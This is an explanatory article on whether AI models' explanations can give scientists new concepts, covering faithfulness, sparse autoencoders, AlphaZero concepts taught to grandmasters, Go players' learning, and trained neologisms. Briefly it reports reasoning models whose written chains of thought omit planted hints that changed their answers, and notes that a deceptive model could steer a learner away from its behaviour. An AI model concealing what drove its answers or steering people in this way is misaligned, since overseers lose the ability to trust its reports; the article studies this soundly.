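# Can explanations from AI models give scientists new concepts, and how can one tell a general pattern from a quirk of the model?

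## What is a model's explanation, and what would make a concept in it new?

Some AI models now outperform the best human experts at particular tasks in games, science and mathematics. These models may have picked up patterns that the experts missed, and researchers have begun trying to extract those patterns in a form that people can learn. Their work draws on interpretability, the study of how trained models reach their answers, and on older philosophical debates about what counts as a scientific explanation. The subject now has its own meetings, such as *Interpretability for Discovery* (2026), a December workshop on novel knowledge in AI models at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

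A model can also pick up regularities that have nothing to do with the problem. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, contrast "problem-level patterns" with "model-specific quirks". A problem-level pattern belongs to the problem or phenomenon and would hold no matter which model someone used to find it. A model-specific quirk comes from one model's data, input encoding, training run or explanation method. The two can look the same to someone reading an explanation.

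### How a model gets from input to answer

A model that reads lung scans, for example, receives each scan as a long list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. The first layer computes many weighted sums of these numbers, each with its own set of stored weights. It typically replaces negative sums with zero, then passes the resulting list to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The last layer turns its list into an answer, such as a probability of disease. The lists between the scan and the answer are the model's internal representations. Each is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers, often thousands.

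Training sets the weights automatically. It starts with random weights, compares the model's answers with the correct ones on many examples, and repeatedly changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The trained model may answer very well, but its weights are a huge set of unlabeled numbers. Language models are trained the same way, except that the input is pieces of words instead of pixels and the correct answer is the next piece of text.

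### Where explanations come from

An explanation is a statement, formula, program, highlighted input or set of examples that a person or a model gives as the reason for a model's answer or for a fact about the problem. The most readable kind is text that the model writes. Large reasoning models are language models trained to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering.

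A model's written steps can leave out what decided its answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions and planted hints in them, such as an answer that the user seemed to favour. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Earlier work had found rates of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. These figures depend on how the cases are classified. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

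Researchers can also look inside the model. Single numbers in an internal representation are a poor place to start, because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the representation as a few active features out of many, so that people can try to name them. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, set out the mechanics. From a representation x, the autoencoder computes a list of features z, often longer than x itself, and then rebuilds x from z alone. Training minimises

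‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where x̂ is the rebuilt version. The squared difference penalises bad reconstruction. The λ term penalises active features, so that for any one input nearly all of them stay at zero. The bet behind the design is that a large body of text covers a great many topics while a single sentence touches only a few.

A person or, more often, another language model names a feature by reading the texts that activate it most and proposing what they have in common. One feature was active on English, French and Spanish passages about the eastern Roman Empire, and was labeled "Byzantine Empire". Such labels are guesses, even when they fit well. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) recall a single unit in an OpenAI network whose value tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Researchers called it the "sentiment neuron", which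 can lead people to assume that the machine's category matches their own, when it probably differs in ways nobody has mapped. There are also doubts about the method, because on 113 tasks of detecting a concept specified in advance, classifiers built on these features did no better than classifiers built on the raw representations. Peng and colleagues accept that result but argue that the method is valuable for finding concepts nobody had thought to specify.

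Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a kind of explanation that falls between written text and extracted features. The company trained its model Claude to describe its own internal activations in words, and these descriptions helped researchers find the training data that had made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answer English questions in other languages.

Sometimes a model's output is itself the explanation, such as a formula that fits a set of measurements, a program that solves a puzzle, or a proof. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. How the model arrived at such an output matters much less, because people can check the output itself. Most outputs are not explanations. AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, solved a prediction problem that had been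 open for half a century, but *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) points out that its predictions don't provide a mechanism by which proteins fold.

### What counts as a concept

Boge and Mosig use the history of scurvy to show what an explanation adds to a prediction that already works. The naval surgeon James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons were an effective remedy, and from 1797 the British navy issued them daily. But the remedy still failed occasionally for more than a century. Nobody knew at the time that boiling the juice to preserve it, storing it in copper, and replacing Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes all made the remedy weaker. Identifying vitamin C in the 1930s explained essentially all of the failures and led to a cheap synthetic version.

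A concept is a compact unit of knowledge that helps whoever has it to solve new cases. For example, a ship's doctor who knows only that lemons work against scurvy, and has no concept of vitamin C, cannot judge whether boiled lime juice will work too. This definition follows *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, in which Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for teachable concepts in the chess program AlphaZero. They call a concept "knowledge" because it is useful for some task (a person who grasps what a beak is can use it to identify birds) and a "unit" because it contains nothing irrelevant. They represent a concept as a direction in the model's space of internal representations. They call this a strong assumption, though one with a surprising amount of support. It may miss concepts that a model stores in a more complex way.

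Peng and colleagues define a concept more narrowly, as a characteristic that an input may or may not have, expressed in ordinary language. This definition suits labelling features, but it excludes concepts that people cannot yet describe, which would be the most interesting to find.

### Grades of novelty

An idea can be new to the person who has it or new in history. Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, based her account of creativity on this distinction, and her *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) treats historical novelty as a special case of personal novelty. The distinction matters for language models because they are trained on a great deal of published literature and can easily surprise a reader with a forgotten result from it.

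The weakest form of historical novelty is a new link between known concepts. Peng and colleagues imagine a researcher who knows what surprise is but doesn't know that surprise in a headline predicts how many people click on it. Boden's examples of combination, such as William Harvey's description of the heart as a pump, also belong here.

A new variable built from known quantities goes a step further. People measured height and weight long before anyone divided weight by the square of height to get the body mass index, a new quantity that they can measure and compare with other things.

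The most demanding grade is an idea for which people have no word, as vitamin C would have been for Lind. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that machines already have such ideas. Their example is from the second game of the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, where AlphaGo's move 37 was very unlike the usual play of top human players. The program may have recognised a general pattern on the board that people had never noticed. But a surprising move is weak evidence for that, and nobody has yet worked out what the pattern would be. Schut and colleagues list sheer computing power among the possible sources of superhuman play, and a move found by brute-force calculation need not have any compact idea behind it.

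Some would deny that this last grade exists, because existing words, in long enough combinations, can describe anything people can understand. Hewitt and colleagues accept much of this, but reply that long descriptions are harder to reason with. Someone without the word "house" could describe a house each time, but would struggle to arrive at "houseboat" or "courthouse". If they are right, the novelty is in having the idea as a single unit to reason with, which fits the definition of a concept rather well.

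The grades affect how hard a claim is to check, not how important it is. Anyone with the right records can test a link between two known concepts, but an idea without a name has to be learned before anyone can test it. A claim made in familiar words can still be important. Friedrich von Kekulé needed only such words to propose that benzene is a ring, yet Boden counts the proposal among the most radical kind of creative act, because it dropped the assumption that carbon atoms form open strings and so made way for aromatic chemistry.

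### Faithful to the model, true of the problem

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did to reach its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. A text generator trained to imitate human explanations will tend to produce plausible ones, but they may not be faithful. Readers cannot judge faithfulness themselves, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so for some inputs it will differ from what the model does, and the useful question is how much it differs and for which inputs.

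An explanation can be faithful to the model but false of the problem, or true of the problem but unfaithful to the model. Suppose a hospital has two scanners. The old one serves the ward for a lung disease and leaves a faint bright line along the edge of every image. The new one serves the outpatient clinic. Engineers train a model on 1,000 scans, of which the old scanner produced 450 of the 500 from sick patients and 50 of the 500 from healthy people. The rule "bright line means disease" therefore gets 900 scans right. The disease thickens the tissue at the base of the lungs, but a rule based on thickening gets only 800 right. The trained model relies only on the line.

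| Explanation for the answer "diseased" | Faithful to the model? | True of the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| The bright line at the edge | Yes | No, the line comes from the scanner |
| Thickened tissue at the base of the lungs | No, the model makes no use of it | Yes |
| An enlarged heart | No | No, the disease does not affect the heart |
| Thickened tissue, after engineers retrain the model on scans from the new machine only | Yes | Yes |

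Which error matters more depends on what people want from the explanation. For a hospital about to install the original model, the unfaithful explanation about thickened tissue is the more dangerous one. Any doctor would accept it because it is medically sound, yet the model would miss every patient at a clinic that had only the new scanner. A scientist studying the disease could live with that explanation, because a true statement is useful however it was produced. The scientist should worry more about the bright line. That explanation is faithful, the line predicts the disease in the hospital's records, and no textbook mentions it, so it looks just like a discovery. A quirk is harder to spot when the idea is new, because doctors know much less that they can check it against.

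Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) cite a real case of this in *From Observation to Insight*. Vafa and colleagues trained models on planetary orbits and then probed what the models had learned. The models predicted the planets' paths accurately but consistently failed to learn Newtonian mechanics, so a perfectly faithful account of one would describe something other than gravity. Posner and colleagues conclude that interpretability is about the model and not the world, and that the problem has to be fixed during training.

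Boge and Mosig are more hopeful. They cite particle physicists who statistically removed certain physical information from the data and found that their model's performance collapsed. The test showed what information the model had been using, but not how. Such a finding is as much about the data as the model, and they think it can support a scientific explanation if people can then test it.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) had earlier described a similar split in Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides the credit for a model's output among its inputs. The method reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much the expected output changes with each, and averages over every possible order. The analyst has to decide what to assume about the inputs still hidden. If the analyst treats them as unrelated to the revealed ones, then in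 a linear model input i gets the credit βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), its weight times its distance from the average, and an input that the model never uses gets nothing. If the analyst instead uses the revealed inputs to estimate the hidden ones, correlated inputs share credit. Chen and colleagues trained a model on data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Under the correlation-based version, body mass index received credit although the model had never used it.

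Chen and colleagues argue that each version suits a different purpose. Someone refused a loan needs to know what the bank's model responded to. On real loan data, the version that ignores correlations was much better at identifying which inputs to change to lower the predicted risk of default. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares little about any particular model. When the researchers simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the correlation-based version recovered more of the 40.

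An explanation can be true to the data without being true of the problem. The simulated drug response depended on those genes by construction. In the invented hospital, though, the bright line is in the data, and a method that follows correlations would still assign it importance.

### From the world to a person

Several steps separate a fact about the world from a person's understanding of it. The world produces data, engineers fit a model to the data, an explanation describes the model, and a person reads the explanation. An error can enter at each step. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar sequence.

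The link from world to data can fail if the records misrepresent the cases people care about, as when nearly all the sick patients pass through one scanner. The link from data to model can fail if the model fits the data poorly, which Murdoch and colleagues call low predictive accuracy. The orbit models show that even a model that fits well can miss the mechanism. The link from model to explanation can fail if the method gives a wrong account of what the model learned (low descriptive accuracy), as in the enlarged heart example. The last link depends on the reader. A highlighted patch at the base of the lungs might mean thickened tissue to one radiologist and a badly positioned patient to another, and Murdoch and colleagues note that a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each need a different account of the same model.

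Success at one link does not show that the others hold. The 900 correct answers in the invented hospital are good evidence that the model fits the records, but the model would give the same answers whether or not the bright line was a real sign of disease. Where accuracy is in doubt, Murdoch and colleagues recommend outside validation, such as a further experiment. Here, scanning the same patients on both machines would be enough.

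## Can people learn a concept that only a machine had?

In the most direct attempt to find out, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, the holders of the game's highest title (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025, the journal version of a 2023 preprint). AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game, so it could have developed ideas of its own. Chess also suits the question because players have built up their knowledge over a long time, which gives a fair picture of what people already know.

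### What people know and what machines know

Schut and colleagues use H for everything people know about chess, including the abilities that come with that knowledge, and M for the machine's equivalent. The two overlap a good deal. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues accurately predicted many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's internal representations. M − H is the part only the machine has, and Schut and colleagues' main example is AlphaGo's move 37. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022), AlphaGo had calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it.

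It is hard to measure how much of a machine's knowledge lies outside human knowledge. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50–65% accuracy in the deeper layers that make it strong. This drop could mean that the deeper layers contain unfamiliar concepts, or that they contain the familiar ones in a form that the detector misses.

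Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and counted how many independent directions the internal representations covered, as a rough proxy for the number of concepts. In layer 19, the last layer of the network's main part, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the grandmasters' games 7,857. In layer 23, which is involved in choosing moves, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw positions showed no such gap (728 against 730), so the difference arose inside the network. The researchers therefore looked for new concepts in these two layers.

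In this comparison, H stands for whatever AlphaZero's network computes from human games. That is a poor substitute for what grandmasters know, because a grandmaster may understand an idea well but rarely get the chance to play it. This weakness affects the rest of the method.

### From a line of play to a vector

AlphaZero's network takes a position, gives each possible move a probability and estimates the likely result. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then uses these numbers to explore continuations, returning most often to the promising ones. The search produces one chosen line of play and many worse lines. Schut and colleagues looked for the idea that separates the chosen line from the others.

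They first looked for positions likely to be difficult by comparing two versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, a gap at which the stronger side scores about 60%. They kept positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions disagreed on the best move, hoping to find ideas the program had learned late in training.

For each position, they recorded the network's internal representation after every move of the chosen line (z⁺) and of a worse line (z⁻). They then solved this problem for a vector v:

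minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every depth t up to T

The product v·z multiplies each number in the representation by the matching number in v and adds up the results. It serves as a score for how strongly the concept is present. The condition requires the chosen line to score at least as high as the worse line at every depth. Suppose that at some depth the chosen line gives (2, 5, 1) and the worse line (3, 1, 1). The vector (0, 1, 0) then scores them 5 and 1, which meets the condition. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in v, pushes most of its entries to zero, in keeping with the idea that a concept should contain nothing irrelevant. (A vector of zeros would also meet the conditions as written, so a working version has to exclude it somehow.)

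Many different vectors can separate two lines, so the researchers added other worse lines, including some that leave the chosen line one or two moves later. With each added line, v must meet more conditions. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. The researchers also left out pairs of lines that the search had rated about equally, because the choice between them may have been arbitrary.

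The resulting vector is a list of numbers without a name. To see what it might mean, Schut and colleagues searched for other positions where the same inequalities held, which they called prototypes. In one of them, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened black king, and most players would capture a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen to the back row and starts regrouping its pieces on the other side of the board. This plan is slow and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept roughly as piece manoeuvres that span the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies.

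### Two filters

Most vectors found this way are of little use. Some apply only to the position they came from, and others represent ideas that every chess player knows.

The first filter was teachability, which is how much a learner improves on unseen cases of a concept after seeing examples. The learner was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved partway through training. For each concept, the researchers picked the latest version that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to match the finished program's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

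Almost any student would improve by studying a much stronger player's games, regardless of the concept. To control for this, the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and these students improved much less on the concept's test positions. After fifty passes through a small set of prototypes, a student reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations of self-play.

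In the control, students trained on a concept's prototypes also did better than the randomly trained students on random test positions. The prototypes therefore seem to have improved the students' grasp of AlphaZero's chess in general, so only part of the improvement can be due to the particular concept.

The second filter was novelty. The researchers extracted k basic directions from the representations of human games (uʰ) and k from those of AlphaZero's games (uᵃ). They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from either set:

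novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖²

The first term is the error left when the concept is reconstructed from the human directions, using the weights β that minimize that error. The second term is the same for AlphaZero's directions. A positive score means that the concept can be reconstructed more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every value of k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

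"Novel" therefore means something like "more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones", even if only slightly. Schut and colleagues chose a numerical measure to avoid arguing over what players would call new. Nearly any complex idea in chess is related to a familiar one, such as giving up material for a long-term advantage.

### Teaching the grandmasters

The four participants, who included former and current world champions, ranked in the top 0.004% of internationally rated players. Each received three or four concepts, different from those the others received.

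In the first phase, the grandmasters tried to solve four puzzles for each concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's continuations. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept or described the concepts in words, and they could not try their own moves against the program. The third phase tested them on new puzzles for the same concepts. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move, but under the preprint's scoring rule, the right move with the wrong reasoning counted as a failure.

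| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The preprint and the journal version give the same figures for the two filters. They differ only on the fourth grandmaster's final score. Schut and colleagues reported it as 44% in the preprint, which fits 7 of 16 puzzles. The journal version gives 7 of 15, which is 47%, but still lists the gain as 6 points.

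For one of the concepts that grandmasters seemed to learn, a grandmaster's score rose from zero to two out of four puzzles. In one of these puzzles, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero plays the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, to g5, where a black pawn can chase it away by advancing to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3. White has used an extra move, but the pawn's advance has weakened the defences around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is a bad trade by the usual count (nine points for six). The trade leaves White with the better position if the black pawn is on h6, but a losing one otherwise.

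In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice directly in front of its own king. The grandmaster called the queen move useful and the pawn advance "not natural". In both puzzles, AlphaZero modestly improves the placement of a piece and makes a sacrifice much later, and both go against ordinary advice about material or king safety. Schut and colleagues admit it isn't clear exactly what the two have in common. They tried to locate the concept by mapping its links to concepts people have already labelled, and found connections with space and recapturing pieces. So the grandmaster may have learned something that neither the grandmaster nor the researchers could define.

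Of the 13 concepts the researchers tested, scores rose on eight, stayed level on three and fell on two. Studying a concept is unlikely to have made world-class players worse at it, so the two falls more likely reflect luck and differences in difficulty between puzzles, though Schut and colleagues also mention overthinking. Luck and differences in difficulty must also have raised some of the other scores.

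### What 103 puzzles can settle

The grandmasters' combined score rose 22 percentage points, from 25% to 47%. If every puzzle were an independent trial, the 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about 4 to about 40 points, which excludes zero but includes both very small and very large effects. The real uncertainty is larger because the puzzles were not independent: each player attempted at least 12 in each phase, four for each concept. If each player is treated as one observation, there are only four observations. All four players improved, which would happen one time in 16 if each were equally likely to improve or decline.

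Schut and colleagues report stronger statistics than these, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept and a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. The average is correct, because the 13 concepts gained 11 puzzles between them. But eight rises and two falls that add up to 11 must vary enough for the usual formula to give a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is therefore less than three standard errors above zero, which is suggestive but far from overwhelming.

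Results for single concepts provide almost no evidence of learning. A player who learns nothing and always has a one-in-four chance of solving a puzzle would go from solving none of four puzzles to solving at least two of four about 8% of the time. Among 13 concepts, one such rise is about what luck alone would produce.

More puzzles would shrink these margins but would not show what caused the improvement, because the grandmasters, unlike the student networks, had no control group. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, a player may simply have learned to distrust the obvious move and look for something strange. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that priming should affect players at this level less because they already search for hidden ideas routinely. That is plausible, but training on prototypes also helped the student networks on unrelated positions, which is a reason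 for caution. Each grandmaster had different concepts, so the researchers could, with fairly little extra work, have tested each of them on another player's concepts as well. An improvement limited to the concepts they had studied would have been much better evidence that they had learned those concepts. The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions need a larger study.

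The puzzles also had to change between the phases, because repeating them would have tested memory. The researchers assigned puzzles to the phases at random, which prevents a systematic bias, but with four puzzles per concept, one phase can easily get the easier ones by chance.

The scoring also treated AlphaZero's move as the correct one, and in the preprint one grandmaster disputed such a move. AlphaZero is far stronger than any human, so a grandmaster who disagrees with it is usually wrong, but even very strong Go programs have blind spots. This is more of a concern here because the researchers deliberately chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero of nearly equal strength disagreed. In those positions, the answer is most likely to depend on which network is used. A grandmaster who learned to predict one version's choices there might have learned a pattern in chess or a habit of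 that network. Chess allows a check that many sciences lack, because anyone can play out the queen sacrifice with an unrelated engine. If White still comes out better, the idea is a pattern in chess rather than a habit of AlphaZero.

There is also some doubt about whether only the machine had these concepts. Three of the four grandmasters solved between 25% and 38% of their puzzles before any teaching, and the first solved none. Schut and colleagues say that the elements of the concept with the bishop and the queen sacrifice are known individually, and that the surprising part is how and where AlphaZero combines them. On the scale of novelty from the previous section, that is a new link between known ideas, or perhaps a little more. The study gives fair evidence that top players can learn to find more of AlphaZero's moves after studying only 12 to 16 examples, but much weaker evidence that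 they acquired particular concepts no human had before.

### Learning from games alone

Players had been studying the machines' games for years before anyone extracted a concept vector. DeepMind released ten of AlphaZero's chess games in December 2017 and about 200 more a year later, and in January 2019 the book *Game Changer* analysed the program's recurring motifs. That June, Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said that he had "become a very different player in terms of style" under AlphaZero's influence. Schut and colleagues cite *AlphaZero Ideas*, a 2022 paper by González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta, for raising preliminary questions about whether players were adopting the program's ideas.

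*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) compared more than 11.6 million decisions by elite players with the recommendations of top engines. The study followed the top 20 players from 1985 to 2021, along with other groups. The quality of play rose fairly steadily over the whole period, and the arrival of neural-network engines had no significant effect on the best players, which is less than Carlsen's remark would suggest. He may still have been right about himself, because a player's style can change without the number of errors changing. Engines had also been stronger than the best humans since the early 2000s, so players may have had less left to learn from the new ones.

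In Go, by contrast, no program could beat a top professional until AlphaGo did in 2016. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They used the Go program KataGo to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's best move. The quality of the players' decisions changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

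They also looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in the records had played before. After AlphaGo, these novel moves came earlier in the game and were better. Before 2016, they scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves, with player and stage of the game held constant. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.12, which reduced the gap to 0.09 points.

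Players might have memorised the program's moves, so Shin and colleagues tested for this. When they removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's first choice, the remaining moves still showed the improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games had reached a sequence with no precedent by move 21, so memory could hardly help from there on. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from the program's best line. They had evidently learned something that worked in new positions, as a concept should.

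These tests do not show what the players learned. Players could get the same results by absorbing a new principle from AlphaGo or by regularly using a program to find and correct ordinary mistakes. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025) describes AI programs as ubiquitous in serious study, both for teaching and for reviewing games. The tests are also circular, as in the chess study, because an AI program judges whether the humans have improved. That is reasonable in most positions because the program is much stronger than the players.

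AlphaGo appeared to all Go players at the same time, so comparing players before and after it cannot rule out other causes. Bilalić and colleagues describe another study by Shin and colleagues that comes closer to an experiment. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to an open-source program of AlphaZero's type, and they did not improve significantly, while players with access did. Soldiers may also have had less time to practise, but the result suggests that the programs helped players improve, beyond any effect of the excitement about AlphaGo.

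In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly different parts of the board depend on each other. They divided each position into groups of stones and contested areas, repeatedly added a stone at random, and used the Go program KataGo to see which parts gained or lost together. From these links they calculated a number they call tension, which is high when one move can change the outcome in many areas at once. To check that the pattern was not an artefact of KataGo, they compared its evaluations with those of another program, Leela Zero.

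Tension in professional Go games was flat from 1980 to 2007, began to climb after 2008, and peaked sharply in 2016–2019. Games after 2016 had consistently higher tension than those of 2000–2015 and came close to Leela Zero's level. Professionals seem to have adopted a machine's way of playing, but the climb began eight years before AlphaGo's victory. Cerioli and colleagues connect the early rise with the first programs to use Monte Carlo tree search, such as Crazy Stone. Those programs were far weaker than top professionals, so this explanation needs more evidence than matching dates.

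The later rise doesn't seem to come from simply copying where engines place their stones. A mixed group of tournament engines played farther from the previous move and closer to the edge than humans did, while modern professionals had shifted slightly the other way, playing closer to the previous move and farther from the edge. These professionals had become more willing to leave several fights unresolved at once, though humans still make errors more often as unresolved fights accumulate.

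## In what forms can a machine's concept reach a person?

The grandmasters and the Go professionals learned from examples, but nobody could state what they had learned. A player can use such knowledge in a game but cannot easily pass it on or let others criticise it. Researchers have therefore tried to express machine concepts in forms that people can write down or discuss, such as new words, conversations and formulas.

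### New words

Hewitt and colleagues argue that a good word has the right level of detail. "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage" is true but too vague to predict a move, while a full list of the network's calculations is exact but too detailed for anyone to reason with. They also argue that the gap between human and machine concepts will widen as machines surpass people, in response to the objection that new words are unnecessary because larger models will gradually come to share human concepts. This argument is more convincing for AlphaZero, which was trained without human games, than for language models, which are trained on human writing.

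A language model first turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new token to Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and trained only its embedding. Each training example contained a question followed by "Give me a [new word] answer", a response with the desired property (such as being a single sentence), and one of the model's usual responses for contrast. Training adjusted the embedding until the new word reliably produced the desired kind of response.

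People cannot read an embedding. But the model can handle the new word in any sentence, including a question about what the word means. The researchers asked Gemma for synonyms and also put twelve open questions to it about the word. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers to these questions into a definition. The researchers then put the synonym or the definition into the prompt in place of the new word and measured how much of the effect remained:

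share of the gap closed = (x − base) / (target − base)

Here x is the average score with the word, synonym or definition in the prompt, base is the score without any of them, and target is the score of the training examples.

| Property of the answers | New word | Definition | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
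| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusing to answer | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The definitions kept most of the effect and the synonyms lost most of it. But the test measures a definition's effect on the model, so a definition can pass and still give a reader the wrong idea. The definition for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters, cut sentences short and misspell things. It did not include errors of fact, so a reader would expect gibberish.

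An even clearer example comes from an informal experiment in which Gemma, asked for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, included "lack". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so the request closed 65% of the gap between the usual length and theirs (27.1 of 41.7 sentences). It also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms". They are useful for controlling a model, but people can learn very little about the concept from them.

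People had chosen nearly all the concepts in these experiments, so the results show that the method can work but not that it has taught anyone something new. One concept, answers that Gemini rates as more probable than a reference answer, came closer to being a machine's own. Gemma produced such answers 28% of the time when the prompt contained five examples and 67% of the time when it used a trained word instead. A new word can therefore convey a concept that has no obvious description in English, though here it conveyed the concept from one machine to another.

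### Conversation

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models should adapt their explanations to the learner, as a good teacher does, rather than give every reader the same written definition. In agentic interpretability, a model keeps track of what the learner knows and misunderstands, and offers explanations without waiting for the learner to ask the right question. Over many turns, the learner also builds a picture of how the model works.

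The proposal draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn best from tasks they can manage with help but not yet alone. Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, give a new concept a name such as "super_chess_37", and design puzzles to teach it in small steps. The player could ask questions, which the grandmasters in the chess study could not do.

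These examples are hypothetical, so there is no measured result to compare with the 83% for written definitions. Kim and colleagues also expect conversation to sacrifice completeness. A discussion that follows one learner's interests may never reach an important part of the model's behaviour, and a deceptive model could steer the learner away from it. For high-stakes uses, they recommend inspecting the model's internals instead. They also suggest combining the two methods. Researchers would alter parts of the network, have the model explain what has changed, and compare its explanation with the alterations they made.

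A conversation also leaves no fixed explanation for other people to examine, although the model could write a summary at the end. The method is harder to test because each learner's replies change the explanation. But trials of human tutors have the same problem, and researchers could still randomly assign learners to a conversation or a written text and compare their scores on new puzzles.

### Formulas

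Anyone can copy a formula, test it on new data and combine it with other formulas. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, extracted formulas from trained networks, beginning with simulations whose laws they already knew. In one simulation, springs with a natural length of 1 connected all the particles. The network learned to predict each particle's acceleration from the current state of the system, and the researchers then recovered the force law from it.

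1. They built the network to suit the problem. One part takes a pair of particles and computes a "message", a list of 100 numbers. The network adds up all the messages that a particle receives, and another part turns the total into an acceleration. Forces add up in a similar way in Newtonian mechanics, but nothing in the training required a message to be a force.
2. During training, they penalised large messages, which pushed most of the 100 numbers towards zero. A force in two dimensions has only two components, so two numbers are enough. Without the penalty, the true force accounted for 3% of the variation in the two most variable message numbers. With it, the figure was 100%.
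3. They recorded the most important message number for many pairs of particles and ran a program that searches for formulas to fit it. The program combines and alters candidate formulas at random, keeping those that are accurate and simple. From the results, the researchers picked the formula at which added complexity brought the largest proportional fall in error.

The formula for the springs was

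1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025

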